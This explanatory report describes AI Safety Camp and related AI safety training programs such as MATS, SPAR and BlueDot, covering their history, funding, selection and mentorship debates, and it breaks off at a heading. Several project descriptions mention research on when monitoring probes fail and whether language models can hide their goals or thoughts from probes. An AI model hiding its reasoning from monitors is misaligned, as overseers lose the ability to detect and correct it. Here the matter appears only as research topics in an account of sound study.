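# AI Safety Camp and the other programs that bring people into AI safety research

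## What AI Safety Camp is and what a talent pipeline means

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time online program in which small teams spend about three months on one project in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It has run in numbered editions since 2018. This kind of work is called field-building because it increases the number, skill or connections of the people in a field, whereas ordinary research adds to the field's knowledge. The camp's teams do produce research, including some published papers, but the organisers describe the camp mainly as a training program in which people learn by doing.

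Participants apply to a specific project. For the eleventh edition, which ran from January to April 2026, the organisers posted 27 projects on the camp's website, and each project's leader chose a team before the end of December. After an opening weekend, the teams met weekly for fourteen weeks. Members were expected to work ten hours a week, or about 140 hours per person, which equals three and a half weeks of full-time work.

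The projects vary a lot. Those in AI Safety Camp's announcement of that edition included one that would simulate a market in permits for large AI training runs, where the regulator can't see everything the companies do. Another would study when "probes" fail. Probes are simple classifiers that researchers use to monitor a model for worrying behaviour. A third project would start a YouTube channel of short videos about the risk of losing control of AI. At the end, the teams present their findings in talks open to anyone. In April 2024, for example, AI Safety Camp held a weekend of ten-minute talks on Zoom, in blocks of five or six, with breakout rooms for questions after each block.

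### The shortage the founders wanted to get around

Linda Linsefors started the camp because she wanted people to work with. In late 2017 she had a PhD in theoretical physics, a job in Sweden building tools to analyse networks, and about a year of studying AI safety online. According to an account she co-wrote a few months later, she went to the Effective Altruism Global conference in London that November to look for a "multiplayer solution", one that would also help others who were stuck in the same way. Tom McGrath, a maths PhD student, overheard her talking about a research retreat and wanted to join. She met Remmelt Ellen, who ran operations for Effective Altruism Netherlands, while couchsurfing. Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson found the Facebook group that she and Ellen had set up, and within a week the camp had an organising team.

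Early in 2018 the team published a proposal for what they then called the AI Safety Research Camp. They wanted to build an "on-ramp", a clear path from interest in AI safety to active research. They thought the bottleneck was that few experts had time to train or organise newcomers, so they designed a program that would need very little of that time. About twenty participants would propose their own topics, form teams of three to five, work online for five to ten hours a week over several months, and then spend two weeks together writing up their work. An experienced researcher would spend one or two sessions of several hours commenting on a team's proposal at the start, and about as much time at the end commenting on its draft paper, much as a peer reviewer would.

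The founders saw that this design would usually lead teams to extend somebody's earlier work, because each team had only a few months and its adviser was mostly absent. They accepted this limitation because they aimed at least partly to produce researchers who would do riskier work later. They also thought the camp would suit people who were unsure about research and wanted to try it without committing to a PhD.

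The organisers planned the first camp, in Gran Canaria in April 2018, as a small pilot in a 12-person apartment. After 32 people applied, they accepted 25, four of whom could not come, and booked a whole hostel instead. Five teams prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together in person for ten days. There were no teachers, and nobody argued that AI safety mattered, because the camp was for people who already thought so.

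The shortage of experts showed up immediately. Many senior researchers were slow to answer emails asking them to advise a team, and the teams ended up contacting advisers themselves. This fits the founders' diagnosis, although they also partly blamed their own rushed planning.

Most of the organisers were exhausted after the first camp. Some participants took over and ran the second with the Czech effective altruism association, in Prague from 4 to 14 October 2018. The call for applicants described a free programme with seven weeks of online preparation in groups of three to five, followed by ten days together.

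### Growth after the move online

In a discussion under AI Safety Camp's fundraiser for edition 11, Ellen recalled that the third edition took place across rooms in a Spanish hotel while he was burned out, and that the organisers hurriedly moved the fourth online when COVID struck. He rates those two as the weakest editions.

It is unclear whether the camp lost much by leaving the hostel. An independent alignment researcher who interviewed participants and mentors for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* expected them to miss meeting in person. They tended to prefer working remotely, though they had not tried both. But Gavin Leech, an alumnus who co-founded the consultancy Arb Research, wrote that the main thing he got from the camp was encouragement to take himself seriously as a researcher, and guessed that this works twenty times better face to face. He was commenting on Arb Research's *Impact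 Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the organisers commissioned in 2023 and 2024.

The online format let the camp grow. In AI Safety Camp's earlier funding case, the organisers counted 251 participants in 74 teams across the first eight editions. The ninth, in 2024, had 159 participants and a staff of two, Linsefors and Ellen. By then the people who proposed the projects also led them and worked in them, so the camp no longer depended on well-known researchers, whose time had been scarce in 2018, for ideas or supervision. Now the organisers' own time was scarce, because they give individual feedback on every project proposal they receive. Linsefors called this the biggest bottleneck in the system.

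Robert Kralisch had joined by August 2024, when *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)* (Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch, 2024) called for project leads for the tenth edition. That edition ran from January to April 2025 with 32 projects, 19% more than the year before. Applications rose 65% to 405, or roughly thirteen per project, up from about nine.

Linsefors then stepped back from organising but stayed on as an adviser. According to AI Safety Camp's later appeal for donations, she has returned to research and the remaining organisers miss having someone like her. Ellen and Kralisch continued as organisers, with Ellen responsible for projects that aim to stop or pause AI development and Kralisch for conceptual and technical research. Edition 11 had 27 public projects, fewer than the year before.

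AI Safety Camp's organisers again asked donors to fund the programme, this time for edition 12, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, agreed to match donations until 31 March 2026. The organisers put basic operating costs at up to $126,000 and promised to examine each project's research assumptions more rigorously during the application process. If edition 12 follows the schedule of recent editions, teams will start work in January 2027.

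### The talent pipeline, and why Linsefors dislikes it

People who run programs like this one often describe a career as a talent pipeline, a series of stages from first interest to established researcher, with different programs serving different stages. Some call it a funnel because fewer people remain at each later stage.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research program MATS, divides talent into "unknown", "informed" and "empowered" in his comments on the Arb study. Informed people understand the scope of the problem. Empowered people can iterate on solutions, and can attract funding or get hired. Kidd thinks that turning informed people into empowered ones costs much more than informing them, and that both MATS and the camp help people make that transition.

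The other programs in this report fit onto the picture roughly as follows.

- AI Safety Fundamentals is a course of readings and group discussions, and sits near the start.
- AI Safety Support, an organisation that came out of conversations at the camp, offered career advice and similar help to individuals, mostly in the early and middle stages.
- The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative reached people while they were still students, through research fellowships, and MATS began under its name.
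- MATS comes late. MATS' call for summer 2026 offered twelve weeks of research under a leading mentor, with a $15,000 stipend and an office in Berkeley or London.

The camp would go somewhere between the course and MATS. Sam Holton, who carried out the Arb study, sees MATS as a next step after the camp for many participants and considers the two programs complementary.

Kidd wants to use the pipeline diagram to decide how to divide funding. He would judge each program by how well it performs its role, and give more money to whichever stage most limits the flow of people to the next. In a comment on Arb Research's study, Linsefors rejected the whole framework. She wrote that funnel models are "not wrong exactly", but that they miss so much that they often do more harm than good. She argued that people's accounts of how they entered the field are less linear than the diagram, and that the diagram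 makes the camp and MATS look interchangeable, or like better and worse versions of the same thing. She could not say where the camp belongs on it, because camp participants are at every stage and some come back.

A software engineer with a full-time job, ten years of experience and a few weekends of reading about AI safety would be near the beginning of Kidd's stages, because she knows little about the problem. Yet her skills might get her hired sooner than most people who know a lot about it. Which program she can join depends mainly on her schedule, since she can find ten hours a week but can't leave for twelve weeks in Berkeley. Linsefors reported that engineers and established academics were already joining the camp for this reason, and Kidd acknowledged that such people might bypass his pipeline. The objection to the stages is a good one in her case, because they leave out her schedule,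 which matters most.

AI Safety Camp's founders wrote in 2018 that the camp might be a natural next step for someone finishing RAISE, an online AI safety course then in development. In a January 2024 discussion of the camp's finances, Linsefors said that some participants come from AI Safety Fundamentals and that the camp helps them go from studying the problem to doing something about it. This progression is a pipeline, but the order isn't fixed. One alumnus commented under the Arb study that he started with the camp after leaving his job, took AI Safety Fundamentals alongside it, and went to MATS afterwards.

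Some people return to the camp. Chris Leong took part in 2020 and came back several years later to lead a project on AI systems that give wise advice, which he found even more valuable than his first time. His path fits the pipeline if "participant" and "project lead" are treated as two stages that happen to share a program. This reading fits Kidd's comment that several MATS alumni credit the camp with helping them learn to lead research. But Linsefors also mentioned someone who led a project one year and joined another person's team as an ordinary member the next, which is a move backwards on the pipeline diagram. She explained that they were lending their expertise to a project that could use it, and she thinks mixing experience levels within a team helps more than it hinders.

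So the pipeline describes one common route fairly well but is a poor way to sort programs, at least when one of them takes in people from every stage. Linsefors admits that she has no neat replacement for it, which leaves funders with little to guide their choice between programs. The camp's organisers were still using the idea about a year after her comments, when their funding case for edition 11 described AI Safety Camp as "part incubator and part talent funnel".

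In the same document, the organisers wrote that the camp is "no longer the sole program" that prepares newcomers to work with others on AI safety, since many others do the same. This admission is more credible because it is awkward to make in an appeal for donations. The organisers thought the field's main bottlenecks were now money for salaries and the management of organisations. Kidd, however, had argued a year earlier that training and mentorship were still scarcer than money, which is close to what the founders believed in 2018. The organisers also argued that keeping a cheap program running costs less than rebuilding it later, and that the camp's openness to unconventional approaches still set it apart from the others.

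## A first project for newcomers: the camp, AI Safety Fundamentals and AI Safety Support

How open the camp is to newcomers depends on what they lack. Its entry requirements cover at least five things: a research record, knowledge of the subject, free time, a suitable location and money to live on. The organisers ask for very little on some of these, but they have recently been able to offer almost no money.

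### What applicants need

Few projects in edition 11 of AI Safety Camp required team members to have done research before. In its invitation to lead a research project, the camp did ask for previous research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an internship at an AI safety organisation, but having completed an AI Safety Camp also counted. Someone with no research experience can therefore join a team one year and qualify to lead one the next.

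AI Safety Camp is online, so location matters little. Its organisers point out that participants can work from their own time zone alongside a degree or a job, although each team has to find a weekly meeting time that suits everyone.

The knowledge applicants need varies by project. For edition 8, AI Safety Camp (2023) told applicants that not all of its fourteen projects required experience in AI safety, mathematics or machine learning, and it welcomed people from fields like cybersecurity and cognitive science. One project, led by Linsefors, was a literature review on the neurological basis of human values. Another developed policy proposals for regulating high-risk AI.

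The listings in AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* ranged even more widely. A study of the psychological risks of chatbots was open to entry-level researchers. A project to contact hundreds of groups campaigning against AI harms was aimed at people who listen well and are comfortable approaching strangers. Adrians Skapars, who led the project on probes, wrote that anyone who understands transformers (the design behind today's language models), activations and binary classifiers is "most of the way there". He wanted applicants to be proficient in Python, but added that ChatGPT could probably handle even the more complicated code.

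Most of these people would not have qualified for Jobst Heitzig's project. He wanted to design AI agents that gently increase the power of humans, without trying to maximise some measure of what humans want. Most of his team needed experience with deep learning, preferably with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Everyone needed a solid grasp of Python and of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematics for making a series of decisions under uncertainty.

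One lead, Jonathan Kallay, wanted to give consumers more leverage over AI companies. He closed his project to "rationalists, transhumanists, etc." because its goal was alignment with the values of most humans. Rationalists are the community around the forum LessWrong, where the camp advertises, so his rule probably excluded quite a few likely applicants.

AI Safety Camp required at least ten hours a week in editions 8 and 11. In its call for edition 9, it asked for at least five, with more for some projects. Many people with full-time jobs can manage either minimum. But participants are usually unpaid, and the lack of pay is the part of the barrier to entry that has become worse.

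In early 2023 the AI Safety Camp organisers could not promise stipends because a confirmed grant had fallen through. If replacement funding came, they planned to pay at least $500 a month. For edition 9 they had $99,000 left for stipends. Linsefors wrote in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* that this money was gone or nearly gone, and that any new money would go first to people from low- and middle-income countries. For edition 10, the camp offered project leads $1,500 for the whole program and warned that team members might get money only if they lived in lower-income countries. When the organisers invited leads for edition 11, they had no stipend money.

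In its funding case for that edition, AI Safety Camp estimated that stipends would add about $230,000 to its costs, with $1,000 going to each team member who said it would help. A $1,000 stipend works out to about $7 an hour over 140 hours, which would not replace a wage in London but could matter a lot to a participant in India. The organisers also argued that stipends make people more likely to stick with a project and let young researchers give up side jobs.

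Without stipends, the camp is cheap to run but can be expensive to attend. The software engineer with ten free hours a week gives up only her evenings, but a student who pays his rent by tutoring might have to give up 140 hours of paid work. He would be better off in a full-time program with a stipend, if he could get into one, even though that program costs far more per person to run. AI Safety Camp's fundraiser for edition 12 covers organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, and lists no stipends. The organisers do intend to use some of the camp's matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for participants from low-income countries.

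### Who gets a place

The camp is "low-barrier" but still selects its participants. Reviewing applications used to take more of the organisers' time than any other part of running the camp, and reviewers were often unsure whether an applicant suited a project that needed specific skills. Project leads now choose the participants instead of the organisers, after writing their own application questions and interviewing promising applicants.

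AI Safety Camp counted 229 applications to join teams for 2022, 219 for 2023 and 222 for 2024. The 2024 camp had 159 participants, probably including about 30 project leads. That leaves roughly 130 places for applicants, so by a rough estimate more than half got in. (The 405 applications for 2025 were a 65% rise, which implies a final count of about 245 for 2024, but the share admitted would still be more than half.) If teams stayed the same size in 2025, only a little over a third of applicants got a place.

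This is still generous for the field. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people outside the usual hiring routes, cites acceptance rates of around 3–10% for selective full-time programs and closer to 20% for part-time remote ones. But a lead who wants the project to succeed has good reason to pick the applicant who already knows the subject, even if newcomers are welcome to apply. Overall acceptance rates don't show how often beginners lose out in this way, which would be useful to know.

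### AI Safety Fundamentals: learning what others have written

AI Safety Fundamentals began in 2021 as a reading course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, after artificial general intelligence, which is roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, put together the curriculum. Participants read papers and essays each week and discussed them in a small online group. A facilitator kept the discussion on the material and helped people who were stuck. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that grew out of this work, took over the course. The camp's organisers say one of BlueDot's founders attended the camp.

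BlueDot now offers more than the original course. The map by cleverhack listed November 2026 deadlines for a course on AGI strategy and another on governing frontier AI (the most advanced systems). It also listed an "incubator week" in San Francisco.

Other programs treat a BlueDot course as a sign that someone is serious. In 2026, ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, looked for people who had taken a first step, such as a BlueDot or university course. The lead of the camp's YouTube project preferred people who had taken a BlueDot class or read a little about AI safety, though newer people could apply.

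A course and a project teach different things. A course participant who reads a paper about probes can learn what a probe is, why researchers want one, and why it might fail on data unlike its training data. If she joins a project on probes, she has to choose a model, train the probe and find examples where it fails. Then she has to work out whether she has found a real weakness or made a mistake in her code. She might spend three weeks on something that turns out not to matter. She can't learn from reading whether she can put up with that, or whether she is good at deciding what to try next.

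Linsefors argued in early 2024 that moving from one to the other is a very big step, and that many of the camp's participants would have taken it later or not at all without the camp. She has met many alumni, so her impression is some evidence, but she founded the camp and was defending it against critics at the time. She also volunteered that one participant in the previous edition regretted joining because they could have learned more by doing other things.

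That complaint is reasonable. Ten hours a week for three months is enough time to read a lot, and a person who knows very little might gain more from reading than from a project. A project makes more sense for someone who has finished a course and would otherwise start another.

### AI Safety Support: help between programs

Some people finish a course or a camp and then have nothing to join. They may not know any researchers, and they may be unsure which skill to work on or whether to apply for a PhD. Linsefors and JJ Hepburn, who had both organised events like the camp, started AI Safety Support for people in this position. They put up a web page in May 2020 and set up an incorporated association in Australia that October. Its stated aim was to fill the gaps in the career pipeline, mostly by helping people do what they were already trying to do.

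AI Safety Support's most regular service was an online discussion day, held since June 2020. Each one had a talk, an icebreaker and small-group discussions on whatever participants had in mind. By November there were two a month, one timed for Europe, Africa and the Americas and the other for Asia, the Pacific, Europe and Africa. Anyone with an idea could present it. Linsefors wrote in a funding request that live conversation was a better way to share early-stage ideas, and that blog posts and papers should come later. AI Safety Support intended the discussion days to complement written forums.

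People new to the field could also book a call with either founder to discuss what to do next. The founders thought they could help callers better understand the possible careers, though they did not claim to have all the answers.

For those who wanted longer-term help, they tried a mentorship program. Mentors had to be at least in the third year of a PhD, or be independent researchers with a few publications. They explained this low standard by saying that in such a new field, these people were already more senior than most. They set no rules for who could be mentored, but asked applicants to be specific about what they wanted. The first round of sign-ups closed on 30 November 2020, and mentoring was to begin in January at the earliest.

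They also helped grow a Slack group for AI alignment that Andrei Alexandru had created. It had channels for finding study partners and following up on the discussion days. Another channel was for graduate school applications. The founders hoped students interested in AI safety could use it to coordinate and end up in the same programs.

All of this depended on two people whose income came from donations. In late 2020 a large donation was late, and two other donors would give only if their gifts were tax-deductible. The founders had already put a survey of career bottlenecks on hold until they had secured a year's funding. Larger grants followed, and by July 2022 AI Safety Support had raised $425,000, with $200,000 each from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund and $25,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Linsefors later returned to the camp.

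The two efforts shared a founder and reached many of the same people, but they helped in different ways. People who presented an idea at a discussion day got an evening of comments, and people who booked a call got advice. Afterwards they still had to do the work, usually alone. At the camp, they would have had a few teammates who had agreed to spend ten hours a week on the same problem until April. However, the camp has to turn people away, while a discussion day can be open to anyone who wants to listen.

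### Who else can provide a first project

Selective programs prefer applicants who have done research, and people can't get research experience if every program expects them to have it already. So at least one introductory program has to take people without it.

According to cleverhack, most of the programs on its map say they require neither a PhD nor earlier machine learning publications. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley states that applicants need no AI safety experience. ARENA, a London bootcamp for engineers moving into alignment, asks for Python and some basic mathematics.

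But experience can still help people get into programs that don't require it. According to the map, Anthropic's fellows program accepts near 1.6% of applicants, from more than 2,000 applications. When so few people get in, an applicant who can show a finished project has an advantage over one who can only show interest. Some programs are also clearly meant for more advanced people. LASR Labs, where small teams write a paper over 13 weeks in London, expects its program to suit people who want to join technical AI safety teams within a year. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about competition than about formal rules.

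A newcomer in 2026 can get that first experience in more places than in 2018. The quickest option is a weekend research sprint, such as Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), which is free and runs online from 11 to 13 December. Applicants can select "no prior experience" in AI safety on the sign-up form. Teams will look for ways to tell whether an AI agent involved in an incident is acting alone or under a person's direction, and submit a written report. Selected teams can continue through a fellowship with further mentorship.

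Sprints reach far more people than the camp. Apart Research's *About* page lists more than 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects across over 50 sprints. More than 100 researchers have taken part in its fellowship, a little over one for every hundred sprint participants, though many participants presumably don't want to continue after the weekend.

A sprint is a better first choice than the camp for someone who wants to find out whether they like this kind of work, because it takes one weekend and has no selection process. It is a weaker test of whether they could do research for a living. Even a participant who works ten hours a day finishes with 30 hours of work, compared with about 140 at the camp, and has little time to discover that their first idea was wrong and try a second.

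University groups offer more continuity to people who live near one. According to its *Membership Application*, CAISH, the Cambridge AI safety group, offers members paper discussions with invited researchers, priority for office space and a weekend workshop in winter. These help members meet researchers but don't give them a project. Impact Research Groups is more like the camp. Students in London spend eight weeks in small teams on a research question, with experienced mentors, and technical AI safety is one of five subjects. Students who can join it get more guidance than they would at the camp, and have little need of the camp for a first project.

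People have the fewest alternatives if they have jobs, live far from such a group, or want to do something other than technical research. Erik Leklem, who had a career in national security and international affairs in the US government, joined an edition 11 project on how the public can influence the use of AI. In a comment on the camp's fundraiser, he wrote that the camp had been a big part of pushing him towards full-time work in AI safety. Such comments are likely to be favourable, and he was already working on AI governance. But a machine learning bootcamp would not have suited him, and he could not have joined a student program in London.

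Most participants will not become researchers. Arb Research, in a study the organisers commissioned, estimated that 5–10% plausibly do. A first project may still help many of the others find out that they would rather do something else, which is easier to learn in ten hours a week than after leaving a job.

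## Project leads and mentors: how the camp differs from MATS

A mentor in AI safety is usually an established researcher who meets regularly with a junior one and comments on their work but does little of it. The camp's project leads, by contrast, work on the project alongside their teams. Whether the camp duplicates MATS depends partly on how much a newcomer loses by having a project lead and no mentor.

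### From Stanford to MATS

MATS began as SERI MATS, under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), whose research fellowships also gave students a mentor. Ryan Kidd was one of the five people in the pilot. He told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the organisers picked all five from the first run of AI Safety Fundamentals. They spent about six weeks in a part-time online reading group and then two months on research projects. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, mentored them. Kidd sent the organisers recommendations, and they invited him to help run the next round. He and Christian Smith took over when the founders moved on.

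*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports 60 scholars and 15 mentors that summer. The program had dropped "SERI" from its name by then. MATS is now an independent non-profit, and its name stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security.

The next MATS cohort starts on 19 January 2027. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows work 40 hours a week for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London. They get $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, and MATS also pays for travel, housing and most weekday meals. They can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when a project gets stuck. MATS allows remote or half-time participation only case by case.

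MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that 2,210 people completed applications for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, or just over 5%. Figures for earlier years conflict. Gavin Leech recalled around 3% for 2023, while Kidd gave about 15% in his comments on the Arb study. They may have counted different things. For summer 2025, for example, MATS's rate was 4.3% of everyone who entered the first stage but about 7% of those who finished every stage. A difference of that size wouldn't explain the fivefold gap between Leech's and Kidd's figures, though.

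MATS is also selective about mentors. Kidd told Haimes that he chose the early ones because he had read their work or they were around the office where he worked. When the program grew, he thought this was an arbitrary way to steer a field. Now about 30 advisers review the candidates. For one recent summer, 275 people applied to be mentors, and MATS rejected roughly 80% of them. In an earlier round, MATS generally accepted people whom the advisers rated at least 7 out of 10, and took some rated between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. Once chosen, the mentors rank the applicants who want to work with them. Kidd calls this a "chain of trust", in which experts choose the mentors, who choose the fellows.

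### The camp's three formats

The camp's organisers have changed their minds twice about where projects should come from. At first, participants proposed their own topics and asked experts for advice. According to Ellen's comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, as the camp began to admit people who had thought less about what to work on, the organisers found a suitable mentor for at most a few teams per edition. Usually they just gave teams a list of willing mentors to contact after choosing a topic.

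Charlie Steiner, who wrote *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, interviewed people from these editions in early 2022. He had expected the camp to be valuable mainly for signalling, because a finished project would show employers what someone could do. After the interviews, he attributed about 35% of the value to "testing fit", 30% to signalling and 15% to the research itself. These percentages are his impressions, but the interviews were fairly consistent. People told him they valued what they learned about themselves, often more than what they learned about AI. Some found out that alignment research wasn't for them, which he counted as a success.

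Steiner was surprised by how little participants got from their mentors. Most mentors put in few hours, so the teams made the decisions, and mentors gave occasional opinions and proofread the final reports.

Most of the people Steiner spoke to had barely had a mentor, so that result doesn't show that newcomers can do without one. When MATS asked its scholars in the winter of 2023–24, 38% named mentorship as the most valuable part of the program, and the average rating for it was 8.1 out of 10. MATS scholars apply partly because of the mentors, so they may be inclined to value them. Still, the simplest reading of both results is that mentors are useful roughly in proportion to the time they give.

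By the time Steiner published, the camp had switched to its second format. In 2022, mentors chose the research problems and participants applied to work on them. Steiner guessed that the organisers wanted to help teams that had been picking bad projects. According to Ellen, about three mentors were a little negative about the experience, three others were somewhat to very positive, and at least half of the teams explored something different from what their mentor had planned.

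The third format, with project leads, began in 2023. The organisers called them "research leads" until they opened the role to people running campaigns and other projects. As in 2022, each team has someone who has thought about the problem beforehand, but in this format that person is also there every week.

### How a proposal becomes a camp project

For edition 11, prospective leads described their project in a standard template. They could submit two proposals but lead only one. They could propose someone else's idea if they understood it and cited whoever had it first. AI Safety Camp guaranteed a one-to-one call to everyone who applied by 28 September 2025. The organiser whose ideas were closest to the proposal then helped to improve it, mostly by commenting on the document. The organisers also asked former leads and a few other trusted people for feedback. Applicants had until 19 October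 to revise, and the organisers judged only the revised version.

In their call for the 2024 edition, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen asked how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded, and whether a remote team could do it in three months. They also asked about possible harms, and would reject a project that they expected to advance AI capabilities more than safety. Because they would be helping the lead recruit a team, they asked whether that person had the skills and time to finish the project.

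A second-year PhD student might want to know whether language models can hide their goals from a probe. Her first draft covers six models and several kinds of goal. On the call, an organiser points out that this would take a year, so she cuts it to one model and one kind of goal. The camp publishes the revised plan in the autumn, and a dozen or so people apply. She reads their answers to her questions, interviews the promising applicants and takes four. From January she spends at least ten hours a week on the project, writing code and running experiments like the rest of the team.

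A camp project lead gives her team far more time than a MATS mentor, who might spend an hour or two a week with each fellow. But she has less experience to offer, and she gets most of her own help before the project begins. Linsefors and Ellen told leads for the 2024 edition that the two of them were "just there at the start". If her probe stops working in week six, she may not have an experienced researcher to ask, while a MATS fellow could go to a mentor or research manager.

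The camp also sets a much lower bar for project leads than MATS does for mentors. For 2024, the organisers rejected a fifth of the general proposals and a third of those for restricting AI development. Applicants to lead a restriction project don't need research experience, but for edition 11 they had to have overseen similar work or present a solid plan for recruiting teammates who had.

### The argument about scarce mentors

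Linsefors defended this design in a discussion under AI Safety Camp's appeal for funds in early 2024. She was answering a critic who wrote that MATS had become more prestigious than the camp, so the best applicants would go elsewhere and the camp might be a poor use of mentors' time.

She replied that the camp doesn't use those mentors. MATS draws on a small pool of well-known people and has to make the most of them. The camp lets anyone apply to lead a project, and finds little-known people who are happy to give their time in return for help with their projects. She argued that after MATS has taken the top mentors and applicants, there are still dozens of people who could mentor and hundreds worth mentoring.

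Kidd's account mostly supports what she says about the numbers. He still considers mentorship the field's main bottleneck, and he told Haimes that at least 100 of the people MATS turns down as mentors are good enough to mentor. He passes their names to other programs.

Her claim that a program like MATS is "not scalable" has held up less well. MATS grew from 60 fellows and 15 mentors in summer 2023 to about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors in summer 2026. The camp also roughly doubled its number of projects over those years, but it has recently shrunk. Money and the organisers' time seem to limit it more than the supply of leads does.

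Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned whether the leads were good enough. He had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that had supported earlier editions, and he explained in the same debate why he advised against another grant. He had looked directly at the leads and teams for the coming edition, which he thought was the 2023 one, and almost none of the research directions excited him. He considered funding only the teams whose directions did, but there were too few. The leads seemed to him markedly worse than in past years, so he didn't think he could learn much about the new camps from the record of the earlier ones.

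This is a serious objection, partly because Habryka still felt good about the fund's past grants to the camp, but it is one person's judgement of research that hadn't happened yet. A researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had taken part in the 2022 edition and donated €5,000 to the 2024 appeal. He was surprised that the new projects seemed no worse on average than those in his own year, which established mentors had proposed. He admitted that he had only glanced at the new projects, whereas Habryka had looked at them closely.

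Linsefors disagreed with Habryka about what the organisers should select for. She thinks there is a significant chance that the solution to alignment is something nobody has thought of yet, and that people will only find it if they can follow their own ideas. So she took a "lets try everything" approach and accepted projects with a reasonable plan, limited risks and a lead who had thought about how the work could make a difference. She wrote that participants are adults who can read the plan and decide whether it is worth their time.

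That works better for experienced engineers, who can probably tell a promising plan from a weak one. People who have just finished an introductory course often can't, and the camp exists partly for them. If Steiner is right that they come mainly to test their fit, a mediocre question may do them little harm, since they can still find out whether they like the work. The quality of the question matters more if they want to learn which questions are worth asking.

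The critic also doubted Ellen's judgement of research, because Ellen had repeatedly shared writing by an outside researcher that the critic and others considered obviously unsound. Ellen defended the researcher's argument but conceded that some of the posts weren't polished enough to share. Linsefors replied that she and Ellen selected projects separately and that she had selected most of them. She has since stepped back from organising, so that answer no longer applies.

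Linsefors also argued that leading a project is much easier than mentoring. A mentor has to help with whatever a junior researcher needs, while a lead has to know one project well, which the organisers have already helped to plan. She acknowledged that inexperienced leads with inexperienced teams might sound like a recipe for failure, but said that leads largely make up for their inexperience by working on the project themselves.

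I would expect this to be true of getting a project finished and less true of learning to choose one.

Researchers often call the second skill "research taste". Kidd told Haimes that people build it mainly by trying many ideas and seeing which work, whether or not their supervisor is good. He also said he hasn't found a reliable way to teach it. Haimes, who works with Apart Research, had met one or two MATS alumni with strong technical skills who were weaker at forming and testing hypotheses. So a well-known mentor doesn't guarantee research taste either, although a good one can presumably stop a beginner from working for three months on a hopeless idea.

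### Who MATS misses

Linsefors conceded that camp participants are less talented on average than MATS fellows, but argued that this doesn't make the camp redundant. She wrote that anyone who thinks only programs like MATS are worth running must believe both that only the top talent matters and that these programs never reject anyone worth accepting. She suspected that the first belief was wrong, though she wasn't sure, and called the second "kind of insane".

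MATS's statements support her second point. Kidd wrote that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. On its application page, MATS encourages people to reapply and notes that it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times. Some of them will have improved between applications, but they were probably not all unsuitable before.

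However, a funder can prefer MATS, even if its selection is imperfect, because they think it misses few of the best people or that the camp is unlikely to find the ones it misses. Kidd told Haimes that MATS rarely rejects very good people, and that a small number of researchers probably account for most of the impact. If he is right on both points, the camp's lower bar brings in many people but not much additional research. Nobody has followed rejected MATS applicants closely enough to settle this.

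Linsefors's best evidence was that some camp participants later get into MATS. Marius Hobbhahn joined the camp's 2021–22 edition, went on to MATS and co-founded Apollo Research, which MATS lists among the organisations its alumni have started. He now mentors MATS fellows. He wrote that the camp influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety, but that MATS did more for him. His case shows that the camp can reach strong people early, though not that MATS would have turned him away at the time.

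People also move from MATS to the camp. Completing MATS counts as enough research experience to lead a project at the camp, and Kidd told Haimes that many fellows have led camp teams during MATS or soon after it. The fellows get practice running a project, and newcomers get a lead who has recently worked under an experienced mentor. In the exchange with Holton under the Arb study, one commenter argued that the field is short of people who can scope a useful project and lead it. The camp therefore depends on established mentors more than its design suggests, because some of its leads learned from them.

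### SPAR: online, but with mentors

A program can be accessible without using project leads. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote like the camp, but it has mentors. The software engineer with ten free hours a week could apply to either program.

SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, about five times as many as the camp had that season. Without moving to Berkeley, a newcomer could work with Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind on how people and AI systems could together identify harmful conversations, or with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT on a benchmark for how well models infer what a user is trying to do.

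SPAR is evidence against the claim that programs with mentors can't grow. It has grown much larger than the camp, partly because it is less strict than MATS about who can be a mentor. Its mentors include professors, independent researchers and people from MATS. One of the independent researchers, Rohan Gupta, proposed to test how well language models can hide their thoughts from probes, which is close to the project that Adrians Skapars led at the camp. This supports Linsefors's view that many lesser-known people can supervise useful work, but it also means that the camp isn't the only program where they do so.

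Gupta's project and Skapars's differ more in the roles of the people running them than in their topics. SPAR mentors supervise and can choose how much of the work to do themselves, while a camp lead has to be an active member of the team. The camp also accepts projects that would be hard to fit under a research mentor, such as organising tech workers to bargain with their employers. SPAR is probably the better choice for someone who wants an expert's guidance on a technical question, if they can get in.

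## Whether the camp brings in new researchers, and at what cost

The most detailed evidence about the camp's effect comes from people with ties to it. The organisers paid for Arb Research's assessment, and the firm's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are camp alumni with friends in the community. Sam Holton, who had no connection to the camp, did the investigation independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. Ellen himself told critics in early 2024 that this was reason enough to take the study "with a grain of salt".

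Holton mainly wanted to estimate conversion, which means turning someone who would not have become an AI safety researcher into one. He reasoned that the camp was too short to change how hard or how well people work in the long run, so its largest contribution was probably extra researchers.

### How Arb counted new researchers

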